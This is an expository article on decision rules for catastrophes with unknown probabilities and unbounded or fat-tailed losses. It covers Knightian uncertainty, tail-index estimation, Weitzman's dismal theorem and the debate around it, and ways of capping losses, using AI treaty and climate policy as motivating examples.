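# Decision rules for catastrophes with unlimited losses and unknown probabilities

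## The decision problem and its terms

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the result depends on facts the chooser does not know. Its standard method requires a numerical probability and severity for every harm that might follow from a choice. For some decisions, nobody can defend one probability over another or name the largest loss that might occur. Economists, philosophers and regulators have proposed several rules for such decisions, and the rules often give different answers.

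*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares the consequences of error in deciding whether governments should sign a treaty that halts progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human abilities. If governments underestimate the danger and refuse to sign, they risk human extinction, but if they overestimate it and sign, they give up economic, military, scientific and medical benefits and may fall behind countries that ignore the treaty.

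The choice must be made without a probability that both camps would accept and without a limit on the loss. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a field in which researchers dispute the scenarios themselves as well as the values of the key parameters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an expert panel put 18 of 24 AI risks above a 10% chance of catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. Catastrophe there meant something like more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a definition that sets a minimum loss but no maximum.

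### Acts, states and payoffs

An *act* is an option open to the decision maker. A *state* is a way the world might be, and a *payoff* is the gain or loss that an act brings in that state. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) formalises these terms with a set C of acts, a set S of states, and a function w(c, s) that gives the numerical payoff of act c in state s. The decision maker wants to maximise w in the true state but does not know which state that is.

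An act is *dominated* if some other act does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Few dispute that the decision maker should drop dominated acts. Choosing among the remaining acts is harder, because which one is best usually depends on the state.

If each state has a probability, the *expected value* of an act is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of its state. A 1% chance of losing 500, with nothing lost otherwise, has an expected value of −5. *Expected utility* puts a utility in place of each payoff, a number for how much the outcome matters to the chooser:

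EU(c) = Σ p(s) · u(w(c, s)), summed over all states s.

The St Petersburg game shows that a gamble can have an infinite expected value but a finite expected utility. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, call it perhaps the most famous example in decision making of a gamble with an infinite expected value. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails, and collects 2^n dollars if that happens on toss n. The chance of this is 1/2^n, so each possible length of the game adds one dollar to the expected value, and there are infinitely many possible lengths. Yet few people would pay more than $20 to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed measuring the prize's utility by its logarithm, so that every doubling adds the same amount of utility. The expected utility is then finite. If the calculation ignores the player's other wealth, the game is worth the same as a sure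 $4.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

All of this takes the probabilities as given, but the economist Frank Knight asked where they come from. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. He distinguished three sources of probability by how well one can group similar cases. With a perfect die, anyone can calculate the chance of a six without throwing it. An insurer cannot calculate the chance of a house fire this way, but can count past fires among similar buildings. Champagne makers likewise treat breakage as an ordinary cost because a nearly constant share of their bottles bursts. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can use neither method and relies on an estimate, because the case is too unlike any other for records of past cases to help much.

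Knight accepted that the manufacturer forms a judgement, and even a degree of confidence in it, but denied that this confidence measures an objective chance. He also thought that cases differ by degree, with none perfectly uniform and none wholly unique. The superintelligence treaty must lie very near the unique end, since nobody has a record of earlier civilisations that built such systems.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, describes cases between risk and pure Knightian uncertainty. A regulator may know that a probability lies between 1% and 10% but know nothing about where in that range it falls, which Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty. If the range is very narrow, the regulator is practically dealing with risk, and if it runs from 1% to 99%, the situation is close to pure Knightian uncertainty. Ignorance is a further step, in which the regulator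 cannot even describe the possible harms.

Many economists reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty. Milton Friedman, following the statistician L. J. Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event, because we can infer one from their choices. Sunstein agrees that we can infer such numbers but denies that this gives them any authority. He points out that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labrador retrievers make about cars and strangers. He borrows another example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist, if pressed, could estimate the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but Elster doubts that anyone would act on the estimate.

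Experiments also provide evidence on how people behave. *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* (Farber, 2022) describes the classic test, in which one urn holds half red and half blue balls and a second holds both colours in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn when red wins, which suggests that they think the second is less than half red. They also prefer the first urn when blue wins, which suggests the opposite. No single probability fits both choices, so Friedman's "as if" does not describe how most subjects behave. A follower of Savage can answer that the subjects are making a mistake, but then the dispute is about whether a probability based on so little evidence *ought* to guide a decision. Farber has some sympathy for the subjects. They know that the urns in the laboratory hold only red and blue balls, but outside it a person who cannot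 tell the mix of red and blue has reason to wonder whether there are green balls as well.

The green balls turn Knight's uncertainty into *deep uncertainty*, where nobody can defend a single probability distribution over the states, and the list of states may be incomplete. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines the term more broadly, to include cases where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes.

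*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares frontier AI with medicine. A drug regulator who worries about liver damage already knows what it is and how serious it is, and needs only to find out how often the drug causes it. For frontier AI, there may be many relevant harms that no analyst has thought of. The paper therefore sorts catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. If analysts leave the third group off their list of possible states, they give the listed states too much probability in total, because they make the probabilities on the list add up to one. One remedy, used in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026), is to add a catch-all state for everything else, though someone must then say what its payoffs could be.

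### Thin and fat tails

In a more optimistic case, the list is complete and only the size of the loss is uncertain. The *tail* of a probability distribution over loss sizes is the part that covers extreme values. As losses grow, their probability falls at least exponentially in a thin tail and more slowly in a *fat tail*, such as that of a power law.

Conte and Kelly (2021) note in *Understanding the Improbable* that a value more than three standard deviations above the mean occurs 0.13% of the time under a normal distribution, but 1.5% of the time under a power law with an exponent of 3. They also fitted a normal distribution to the damage from US hurricanes. The fit implied that one storm in a hundred would cost more than $31.1 billion, but three of the last 71 did.

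Records for hurricane intensity and damage also behave differently. The most intense hurricane in Conte and Kelly's survey exceeded the previous record by about 1%, as expected with a thin tail. The costliest storm since 1980 caused 10% more damage than the second costliest, which caused 44% more than the third.

The simplest power law starts at 1. For any x of 1 or more,

P(loss > x) = x^(−a),

where *a* is the *tail index*. A smaller index means a fatter tail. The mean loss is 1 plus the integral of x^(−a) from 1 to infinity, which comes to a/(a−1) when a is greater than 1. When a is 1 or less the integral grows without end and the mean is infinite.

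| Tail index a | Chance of a loss above 1,000 | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 |
| 1.1 | about 1 in 2,000 | 11 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | infinite |
| 0.7 | about 1 in 126 | infinite |

With a = 2, losses between 1 and 10 contribute 1.8 to the mean, losses between 10 and 100 contribute 0.18, and each further tenfold band contributes a tenth of the one before. With a = 1, every band contributes 2.3, because losses ten times as large are exactly a tenth as likely, so the total grows without limit. Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" about climate policy builds on fat tails of this general kind.

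Indices this low occur in practice. Chen and Wang collect estimates of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses and 0.6 to 0.7 for both nuclear accidents and cyber losses.

### How little a sample reveals about the tail index

When losses have a fat tail, the average of past losses is a very poor estimate of the mean. If a is 1.1, for example, the true mean is 11, and on average only one loss in 1,000 will exceed about 530. But losses above 530 supply more than half of the true mean, so a typical sample of 1,000 losses will have an average well below 11. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) recommends estimating a first and then calculating the mean from it, because the index accounts for rare events that the data do not yet contain.

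That is better, but it requires estimating the tail exponent a. The usual method, the Hill estimator, uses only the k largest observations, and its relative error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the top 1% to 5% of the data, so 100 usable observations require between 2,000 and 10,000 recorded events. If an analyst with 100 usable observations estimates a at 1.1, the 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 1.3, and the mean loss could be anything from a little over 4 to infinity.

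Overestimating the tail index is more harmful than underestimating it, because it makes a catastrophe seem less likely than it is, while underestimating it leads to wasteful caution. Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart (2026) show in *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* that a fixed error in the index distorts the estimated probability of an extreme loss by a factor that grows without limit as the loss grows. If the true index is 1 and the estimate is 1.1, the analyst understates the chance of a loss above a million by a factor of about four, and of a loss above a trillion by a factor of about sixteen. Taleb argued in *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents* (2012) that estimates from samples tend to be too high.

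Both calculations assume that the tail is a power law. Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman warn in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) that rival distributions are hard to rule out even when the data follow a power law, and that a power law can fit well even when they do not. Gösgens and colleagues describe a worse possibility, that a distribution can look thin-tailed over the whole range anyone has sampled and turn fat-tailed only beyond it. If a single draw has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the point where the change begins, a thousand draws have at most a 0.1% chance of revealing it, and for a catastrophe that has never happened there is no sample to examine.

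### Three kinds of enormous loss

People call very different things "unlimited" losses, and the rules treat them differently.

Some losses are *infinite*, such as eternal damnation, if one takes it to be infinitely bad. Multiplying an infinite loss by any probability above zero gives infinity, so a one-in-a-billion chance of the loss has the same expected loss as a one-in-two chance.

An *unbounded loss* is finite in every state but has no upper limit across states. Its expected value can still be infinite. In the St Petersburg game, for example, every prize is finite but the expected gain is infinite. Losses that follow a power law with a tail index of 1 or less also have an infinite expected value.

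Other losses are enormous but have a *known cap*. For example, the extinction of everyone now alive would mean a little over eight billion deaths, and the number could not be higher, however people value each death.

Extinction may belong in the unbounded group if future people count as part of the loss. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) estimates that about 100 billion people have lived so far. The number still to come is unknown, but the paper puts its expected value at around 10^30, mostly because of scenarios in which humanity spreads to other galaxies and most people exist in digital form. Very pessimistic assumptions about those scenarios still give about 10^28. A cap based on the number of stars that humans could ever reach would depend on guesses about physics and technology, and would be so high that it barely limited the loss. Whether extinction is an unbounded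 loss therefore depends partly on the ethical question of whether people who are never born count among those who lose.

Because the world is finite, every real loss arguably has a cap. Chen and Wang accept this for money but keep their infinite-mean models, because these often fit the data better and because cutting off the tail can give varying or even misleading results. Conte and Kelly also think that bounds must exist in practice. They read an estimate of infinite variance or an infinite mean only as a sign that the data contain few or no observations near the bound. That seems right, and it means that a capped loss differs in practice from an unbounded one only if the analyst has grounds for putting the cap in one place rather than another.

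### The regulator's table

For example, a regulator must decide what to do about a new technology that is either safe or dangerous. *Proceed* lets developers release it freely. *Safeguards* allows release under controls that cause some loss if the technology is safe and prevent nine tenths of the damage if it is dangerous. *Stop* forbids release.

| Act | Technology is safe | Technology is dangerous | Dangerous, base case (L = 1,000) |
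|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | +10 | −L | −1,000 |
| Safeguards | +7 | −L/10 | −100 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the base case, the loss from a disaster under Proceed is a hundred times the gain from success. The probability p that the technology is dangerous lies between 0.1% and 10%, and the regulator has no grounds for favouring any part of that range. This is bounded uncertainty in Sunstein's sense. The choice of act does not change p, so safeguards can reduce the damage from a dangerous technology but not the chance that it is dangerous.

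No act is dominated, because Proceed has the best payoff if the technology is safe, Stop has the best payoff if it is dangerous, and Safeguards has the second-best payoff in both cases.

The loss is capped when L is fixed at 1,000. It is unbounded if L can rise with no stated limit, and fat-tailed if L is drawn from a power law. The table also makes the regulator's problem easier by listing only two states, with no row or column for anything that nobody has thought of.

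## Expected utility when extreme losses are not rare enough

To use expected value, the regulator needs a single value for the probability p and a single average for the loss L. The table then gives these expected values:

Proceed: 10(1 − p) − pL

Safeguards: 7(1 − p) − pL/10

Stop: 0

Proceed beats Safeguards when p is below 3/(3 + 0.9L), and Safeguards beats Stop when p is below 7/(7 + 0.1L). At L = 1,000, these thresholds are 0.33% and 6.5%. Both are within the 0.1% to 10% range that the regulator considers possible, so each act is best for some p in that range.

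| p | Proceed | Safeguards | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.99 | 6.89 | 0 |
| 1% | −0.1 | 5.93 | 0 |
| 10% | −91 | −3.7 | 0 |

Once L exceeds about 3,300, Proceed is no longer best at any p in the range, and once L exceeds about 70,000, Stop is best even at p = 0.1%. As L grows further, both thresholds for p approach zero. If nobody can state a limit for L, Stop is best at any positive p, and evidence that p is small does not make either of the other two acts preferable.

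A similar problem arises when L follows a power law, because expected value depends only on the mean of L. Suppose L is 100 times a draw from the simple power law. With a tail index of 1.3, the mean of L is 433, and Safeguards has a higher expected value than Stop for p up to about 14%. With an index of 1.1, the mean is 1,100 and the threshold drops to 6%. With an index of 1, the mean is infinite and Stop has the higher expected value at every positive p. A hundred usable observations are too few to distinguish reliably between these three indices.

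When the mean loss is infinite, expected value also can't be used to compare the acts that still carry risk. Safeguards prevents nine tenths of every loss, but a tenth of an infinite expected loss is still infinite, so Proceed and Safeguards both have an expected value of minus infinity. A regulator who could not stop the technology, perhaps because other countries would release it anyway, would get no guidance on whether to use safeguards.

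Capping the loss at everything people have can still leave expected utility infinitely negative, because people with almost nothing left value each remaining unit very highly. The dismal theorem shows how this happens.

### The price of a sure unit of future consumption

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, built a model with two dates, today and roughly two centuries from now. Consumption today is 1. Future consumption, C, is whatever remains after climate damage. People have constant relative risk aversion η, so for any η other than 1 their utility is

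U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1 − η).

*Marginal utility*, the value of a little extra consumption, is then C^(−η). Weitzman treats 2 as a plausible value of η. When η is 2, marginal utility quadruples if consumption halves, and rises to 10,000 times its current level if consumption falls to 1% of today's.

Suppose that society could buy a guarantee of one small extra unit of consumption in the future, whatever the climate does. The most it should pay today is the expected marginal utility of that unit, multiplied by a factor β that discounts future utility:

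price = β · E[C^(−η)].

Weitzman writes Y for ln C, the natural logarithm of future consumption. Y is zero if people in the future consume as much as people today, and it falls without limit as C approaches zero. Since C = exp(Y),

price = β · E[exp(−ηY)].

### What happens when the spread is unknown

If Y has a normal distribution with mean μ and a known standard deviation s, the price is finite:

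price = β · exp(−ημ + ½η²s²).

But the price grows very quickly with s. With η = 2, μ = 0 and no discounting, it is exp(2s²), which is 1.6 when s is 0.5, 7.4 when s is 1, about 3,000 when s is 2 and 66 million when s is 3.

Nobody knows the true value of s for the climate's effect on consumption. A Bayesian analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for s before seeing any data, and updates it after each observation. Weitzman uses a prior proportional to s^(−k), where k loosely represents the strength of prior knowledge. He defends this form by arguing that a decision should not depend on the units of measurement.

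After n observations, the probability density of a very large s is proportional to s^(−(n+k)). Each new observation reduces this density by only one more factor of s. The price at a given s grows like exp(2s²), which eventually outgrows any power of s, so the average price over all values of s is infinite.

The distribution of Y itself leads to the same result. Mixing normal distributions with different spreads produces a *Student-t* distribution, which looks nearly normal in the middle but has power-law tails. If x is the depth of the fall, so that Y = −x and C = exp(−x), the density at large x is proportional to x^(−(n+k)). Marginal utility at that depth is exp(ηx). The next table shows the product of the two for η = 2 and n + k = 10, leaving out constants.

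| Depth x | Share of today's consumption left | Marginal utility | Density | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 22,000 | 1.0 × 10^−7 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 4.9 × 10^8 | 1.0 × 10^−10 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 2 × 10^−7 % | 2.4 × 10^17 | 9.8 × 10^−14 | 23,000 |
| 30 | 9 × 10^−12 % | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^−15 | 1.9 × 10^11 |

As losses grow, their probability shrinks polynomially, while the value of a unit of consumption grows exponentially. The price is the total area under the product of the two, so it is infinite.

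Weitzman's theorem covers almost any distribution with an unknown scale, not just the normal distribution. It even covers a uniform distribution, which would rule out losses beyond a certain point if its scale were known. The theorem also covers any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above some positive number as consumption approaches zero.

John Geweke published the core of this argument in 2001, as Weitzman acknowledges. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, explains that Geweke was studying how people learn in models of economic growth. If consumption is lognormal with a known mean and variance, expected utility is finite for every η. If people must learn the mean and variance from data, expected utility is finite only if η is exactly 1. It is finite in that case because logarithmic utility is simply Y, which can have a finite average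 even with power-law tails. Even at η = 1, however, the price of a sure unit is infinite. Weitzman combined Geweke's example with a more general result about tails by Michael Schwarz, and applied the two to climate policy.

### Why more data does not help

In the table above, the product of density and marginal utility falls at first, then rises beyond a depth of x = (n + k)/η. When n + k = 10, the turning point is x = 5, where people have 0.7% of today's consumption. When n + k = 100, it is x = 50, where they have about 2 × 10^−22 of today's consumption. More data moves the turning point to larger losses, but the product always rises beyond it.

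Weitzman describes this as pointwise but not uniform convergence. If consumption cannot fall below some fixed floor, enough data will bring the calculated price arbitrarily close to its true value. But no amount of data is enough for every possible floor, because the tail dominates again when the floor is low enough.

If the world consumes about $100 trillion a year, 2 × 10^−22 of that is a few millionths of a cent, shared by everyone alive. With a decent amount of data, the infinite price therefore comes entirely from levels of consumption at which nobody could survive. The practical question is where to set the minimum level of consumption in the calculation.

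### Weitzman's floor

Weitzman sets the floor, D, at a starvation level below which people die. He derives it from λ, a number modelled on the value that people place on their own lives. If a person would give up 1% of a year's consumption to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death, λ is 100, which is roughly what studies of such choices find. If the utility of death is zero, then for η above 1

D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1)).

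With η = 2 this is 1/(1 + λ). The price is now finite, but it depends on λ, and the formal version of the dismal theorem is that, for any n and k, the price grows without limit as λ does. For a catastrophe, λ has to represent the value of civilisation, or of all life on Earth. Weitzman thinks this value is much larger than 100 but does not know how much larger.

In his example, λ is 1,000 and a life-ending catastrophe has a probability of 0.5%, so society should give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid it. When η = 2, this share is λq/(1 + λq), where q is the probability of the catastrophe.

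| λ | Floor D | Marginal utility at the floor, relative to today | Share of consumption worth giving up to avoid a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 100,000,000 | 98% |

Weitzman admits that the floor is ad hoc and defends it only as better than the alternatives. He concludes that a simulation of climate policy has to include losses of up to 99% of consumption, and perhaps more, before the modeller can safely discard the rest of the tail. No model at the time included losses that large. Others have since proposed different utility functions or, like Robert Pindyck, a direct cap on marginal utility.

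### The warming probabilities of 2009

Weitzman also wanted to show that the climate's tail was fat. He took 22 studies of *climate sensitivity* that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had cited in 2007. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. On average, the studies gave a 5% chance that it exceeds 7°C, and from them he estimated about a 1% chance that it exceeds 10°C.

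He then added the greenhouse gases that warming would release from permafrost and other natural stores. Sensitivity equals 1.2/(1 − g), where g measures the strength of feedbacks, and in his calculation these releases add 0.067 to g. That raises a sensitivity of 3°C to 3.6°C, but one of 10°C to 22.6°C. Rounding down, Weitzman put the chance of more than 10°C of warming over about two centuries at 5%, and the chance of more than 20°C at 1%. He called these numbers "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

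Weitzman's figures are now of historical interest. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report of 2021 gave a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. These ranges should be compared with Weitzman's figures before he added the natural stores, and they are much narrower at the top. Conte and Kelly also report that studies of the modern temperature record had reduced the uncertainty, especially in the upper tail. But they know of no study that tests whether the remaining probability declines exponentially or as a power law, which is what matters for the theorem. The theorem also concerns consumption rather than temperature, and there is almost no evidence on how economies would perform after 7°C of warming.

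Nordhaus argued that Weitzman overstated the uncertainty by averaging the studies' 95th percentiles, which is like giving a sample of 10 and a sample of 10,000 equal weight instead of pooling them. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that the studies used different models and methods, so they were not repeated samples from one source. He added that he would still find the 5% chance disturbing even if Nordhaus's method cut it to 2%.

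Nordhaus also proposed a cap on climate sensitivity. He compared temperature and carbon dioxide over 400,000 years using Antarctic ice cores. Carbon dioxide causes warming, but warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the comparison overstates the sensitivity, and he could treat the result of about 12°C as an upper limit. With this cap, the temperature distribution no longer has a fat tail.

But a limit on temperature does not limit the damage. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, accepts that physics may limit the warming by any given date, but points out that the usual damage formulas leave people with some consumption at any temperature, even one at which their blood would boil. If consumption instead reaches zero at some finite temperature, and that temperature has any positive probability, expected utility is minus infinity whenever η is 1 or more.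 This argument requires a utility function that treats zero consumption as infinitely bad, but it does not require a fat tail or Bayesian updating.

### The first unit and the total bill

Weitzman's infinite price applies to the first sure unit of future consumption. Several economists pointed out that this price does not imply that society should pay an infinite amount, or even most of what it has. Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, show that where Weitzman's price is the right one, the best amount to spend on protection is finite.

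For example, suppose that future consumption will equal today's, except for a 1% chance that it will be zero. With η = 2, the first unit stored for the future is infinitely valuable, because it might be all that someone has. Once people have stored something, the worst case is no longer zero, and each further unit is worth less. Without discounting, the best amount to store is about 13% of today's consumption. If the chance of zero is one in a million, it is about 0.6%, even though the first unit is still infinitely valuable. Larry Karp, whose argument Conte and Kelly report, showed that society would never transfer more than half of its consumption to the future in this way.

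This rules out the literal reading of the theorem if people can store consumption with certainty, but in the worst catastrophes they cannot. McKitrick's *Cheering Up the Dismal Theorem* describes an asteroid that is certain to kill everyone. Insurance for the generation after the impact would be worthless, because nobody would be alive to collect the payout. When survival is at stake, the useful question is how much to pay to make the catastrophe less likely or less severe.

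Millner therefore replaces the sure transfer with spending that changes the probabilities of high temperatures. Suppose future consumption is proportional to T^(−m) at a high temperature T. For η above 1, the utility loss then grows as T^(m(η−1)), and its expected value is finite only if the tail index of temperature is greater than m(η−1).

Nordhaus's climate model uses m = 2, so with η = 2 the expected loss is finite only if the tail index exceeds 2. A well-known distribution of climate sensitivity by Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker has an index of 1, which makes the expected loss finite only if η is below 1.5. With Weitzman's later estimate of m, about 6.7, η would have to be below 1.15. Moderate risk aversion is therefore enough to produce an infinite expected loss in this model.

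How much society should spend depends on how the spending changes the tail. If the expected loss is finite even without any spending, ordinary cost-benefit analysis works. If society must spend some amount before the tail becomes thin enough, it should spend at least that much. If no amount makes the tail thin enough, the calculation implies that society should give up everything it has, and the theorem applies to total spending as well as to the first unit. This last case includes Safeguards in the regulator's table when L has a tail index of 1 or less, because Safeguards divides every loss by ten without changing the index.

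Horowitz and Lange also accept that problems remain when protection is unreliable. An analyst then needs to know both how much an investment returns in each future state and how much people in that state would value the return. As Conte and Kelly explain, the less likely an investment is to pay off in the worst states, the *more* society should invest, until it invests everything. This recommendation is odd because most people would take a protective measure's unreliability as a reason to spend less on it.

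Nordhaus objected that the theorem does not include policy. If no policy can prevent the very worst asteroid strikes, those strikes are equally bad under every policy and should not affect the choice of policy. He is right that an infinite expected loss does not by itself favour any action. Millner's model resolves this objection only for policies that affect the tail, and nobody has established how strongly real climate policies affect it.

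### Disputes over the tail and the utility function

Nordhaus looked for evidence of the tail in falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Declines of more than 50% occurred in 1.1% of his country-years, and the distribution of declines of at least 15% had a tail index of about 4.2. If 1/C follows a power law, the price of a sure unit is finite when the tail index is greater than η, so an index of 4.2 is well above the minimum needed at η = 2.

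The evidence is weaker for the most extreme declines. For falls of more than 70%, Nordhaus estimates the index at 2.36, give or take 0.75, and notes that this margin is too small because the periods overlap. The index could easily be below 2. The countries in the sample could also trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, which would not be possible in a global collapse.

Nordhaus and Weitzman also differ in which variable they give a fat tail. Nordhaus chooses consumption and Weitzman chooses the logarithm of consumption. Weitzman's choice makes disaster far more likely. If 1/C follows the simple power law with an index of 3, the chance that consumption falls below 1% of today's level is one in a million. If ln(1/C) follows the same power law, the chance is about one in 100.

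McKitrick's main objection also concerns the logarithm. He argues that ln C poorly approximates the percentage change in consumption when the change is large. This criticism fails because Weitzman defines Y as ln C and does not use it as an approximation.

McKitrick instead gets finite prices by assuming that future consumption lies between two fixed limits, with every level in between equally likely. With η = 2, a discount factor of 0.01 and an upper limit 50% above today's consumption, he finds that a sure unit of future consumption is worth 0.9% of a unit today if the worst case is a 25% loss, and 13.3% if it is a 95% loss. He considers a 95% loss extreme enough for anyone. Extending his formula gives 67% for a 99% loss and 667% for a 99.9% loss, so his price depends on the assumed worst case just as Weitzman's depends on D.

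Millner questions Weitzman's prior, which represents complete ignorance about a scale parameter, because he sees no good reason to think that consumption growth has such a parameter. The principle of maximum entropy, another standard way of representing ignorance, gives a prior for s that falls exponentially. Millner argues that this makes the tail of Y thin, and it does remove the power law. In Weitzman's normal example, however, the price remains infinite, because exp(2s²) grows faster than any simple exponential shrinks. To make the price finite, the analyst would have to assume that large values of s become improbable about as fast as exp(−2s²), or that s has a maximum.

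Millner finds the objection to the utility function strongest. Nordhaus gives the example of a killer asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. With η above 1 and no floor, society should pay even if the probability of impact were 10^−20, or 10^−1,000,000. Societies accept tiny risks of total ruin when removing them would be prohibitively expensive, so Nordhaus would treat near-zero consumption as extremely, but not infinitely, bad.

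### Weitzman's replies

Weitzman replied to Nordhaus that an analyst can remove the infinity by changing the utility function or cutting off the tail, but the result then depends on exactly how the analyst does so. He said that this dependence, rather than the infinity, had always been his point. He also noted that Nordhaus's own climate models use constant relative risk aversion.

Weitzman gave damage at high temperatures as another example of this sensitivity. Economists usually assumed that warming of T degrees divides consumption by 1 + bT², with the constant b fitted to damage at low temperatures. Weitzman preferred to multiply consumption by exp(−bT²). If both formulas give a 3% loss at 2°C, they stay close for modest warming. At 20°C, where no data can show which is right, the usual formula leaves people with 24% of their consumption and Weitzman's leaves them with 5%. At η = 2, an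 extra unit of consumption is then worth about 17 times what it is worth today under the usual formula and 440 times under Weitzman's.

Nordhaus had suggested that people could wait, learn how sensitive the climate is, and change course if the sensitivity turns out to be high. Weitzman thought this too optimistic, because about 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the atmosphere is still there after 100 years and about 20% after 1,000. He called the hope of a timely correction "an article of faith". Later models that Conte and Kelly survey give Nordhaus's suggestion more support. In one, by Kelly and Zhuo Tan, observations thin the tail considerably within a few decades, and the best policy is close to what it would have been if people had known the sensitivity all along.

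Nordhaus also worried that the theorem would apply to countless other remote disasters. Weitzman replied that there are perhaps half a dozen serious candidates, among them pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". He argued that each may deserve its own rough analysis, and that the existence of others is no reason to ignore any one of them.

Weitzman later conceded a good deal. *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Weitzman, 2013) calls the infinite result "absurd" and concludes that something must be very wrong with the model behind it. He lists several possible causes, including the fat tail, the utility function, the timing of the worst damage and expected utility itself. He also calls Millner's overall assessment of the criticisms fair. He keeps the theorem as a warning that analysts should examine extreme damages and their probabilities before leaving them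 out.

The same paper contains a simpler model, in which cutting emissions raises future consumption by a small fixed percentage in every state. People who have almost nothing therefore gain very little from a cut, unlike from the sure unit in the 2009 model. But the cut's value is proportional to the average of C^(1−η), which can still grow without limit when η is above 1. In an example with η = 2, there is a 1% chance of catastrophe, and consumption otherwise stays at today's level. If the catastrophe leaves people with 1% of today's consumption, a small cut is worth about twice as much as it would be with no risk of catastrophe. If it leaves them with 0.1%, the cut is worth eleven times as much.

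## Putting a bound on loss or utility

An analyst can get a finite answer from a fat-tailed distribution by discarding its far end, capping the physical loss, limiting marginal utility, or choosing a utility function that works with fat tails. All four methods are mathematically sound, but they differ in how sensitive the answer is to the chosen bound.

### Discarding the tail or capping the loss

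Suppose that losses follow the simple power law with tail index a. To discard the tail, an analyst assumes that losses above some level M are impossible and scales up the other probabilities until they add up to one. To cap the loss, the analyst keeps the probability of losses above M but counts each of them as M. The capped mean is

1 + (M^(1−a) − 1) / (1 − a),

or 1 + ln M when a is exactly 1. With a = 0.7 and M = 1,000, about 0.8% of losses exceed M. Capping them gives a mean of 24 and discarding them gives a mean of 16, so it matters whether the analyst thinks that worse losses cannot happen or only that they are no worse than M.

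In the regulator's table, let L again be 100 times a draw from the power law, now with a cap. The next table shows the highest p at which Safeguards has a higher expected value than Stop.

| Largest possible L | a = 1.1 | a = 1 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10.5% | 8.1% | 2.8% |
| 100 million | 7.6% | 4.5% | 0.34% |
| 100 billion | 6.7% | 3.1% | 0.04% |
| No cap | 6.0% | 0 | 0 |

When the index is 1 or more, a rough guess at the cap is good enough for many purposes, because a thousandfold error changes the threshold by less than a factor of two. When the index is 0.7, the same error changes the threshold by a factor of about eight.

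Weitzman objected to cutting off tails for this reason. An analyst who cuts off a thin tail can know that the calculation still captures nearly everything important, but nobody can give that assurance when the tail is fat and there is no agreed limit on damage. He called the usual practice of dropping small probabilities "arbitrary and problematic".

Physics may supply a less arbitrary cap. Millner describes a simple model in which a more sensitive climate also takes longer to warm. If carbon dioxide suddenly doubles, the warming after t years is

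T(t) = S[1 − exp(−K√t / S)],

where S is the climate sensitivity and K is a constant. As S grows without limit, T(t) approaches K√t, so warming by any given date is finite even if the sensitivity could be anything. The cap itself rises with time, however, and it limits the temperature rather than the damage.

Conte and Kelly survey calculations that use such caps. Costello and colleagues cap warming and find that people would pay 3% to 5% of their consumption to eliminate all climate damage, whether the cap is 20°C or 50°C. The choice of cap makes little difference because their model assumes that 11°C of warming reduces output by only 20%. Newbold and Daigneault instead set a minimum level of consumption. They find that society should pay 10% of its consumption each year to prevent all warming if the minimum is 0.5% of today's level, and 99% if it is a ten-millionth of today's level.

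Those two answers differ widely, but they may support the same policy. Conte and Kelly point out that in Nordhaus's climate model, eliminating carbon emissions costs 7.4% of world output. A society willing to pay 10% would already choose zero emissions, so a lower minimum would not change its decision unless the society could buy further protection.

### Floors and ceilings

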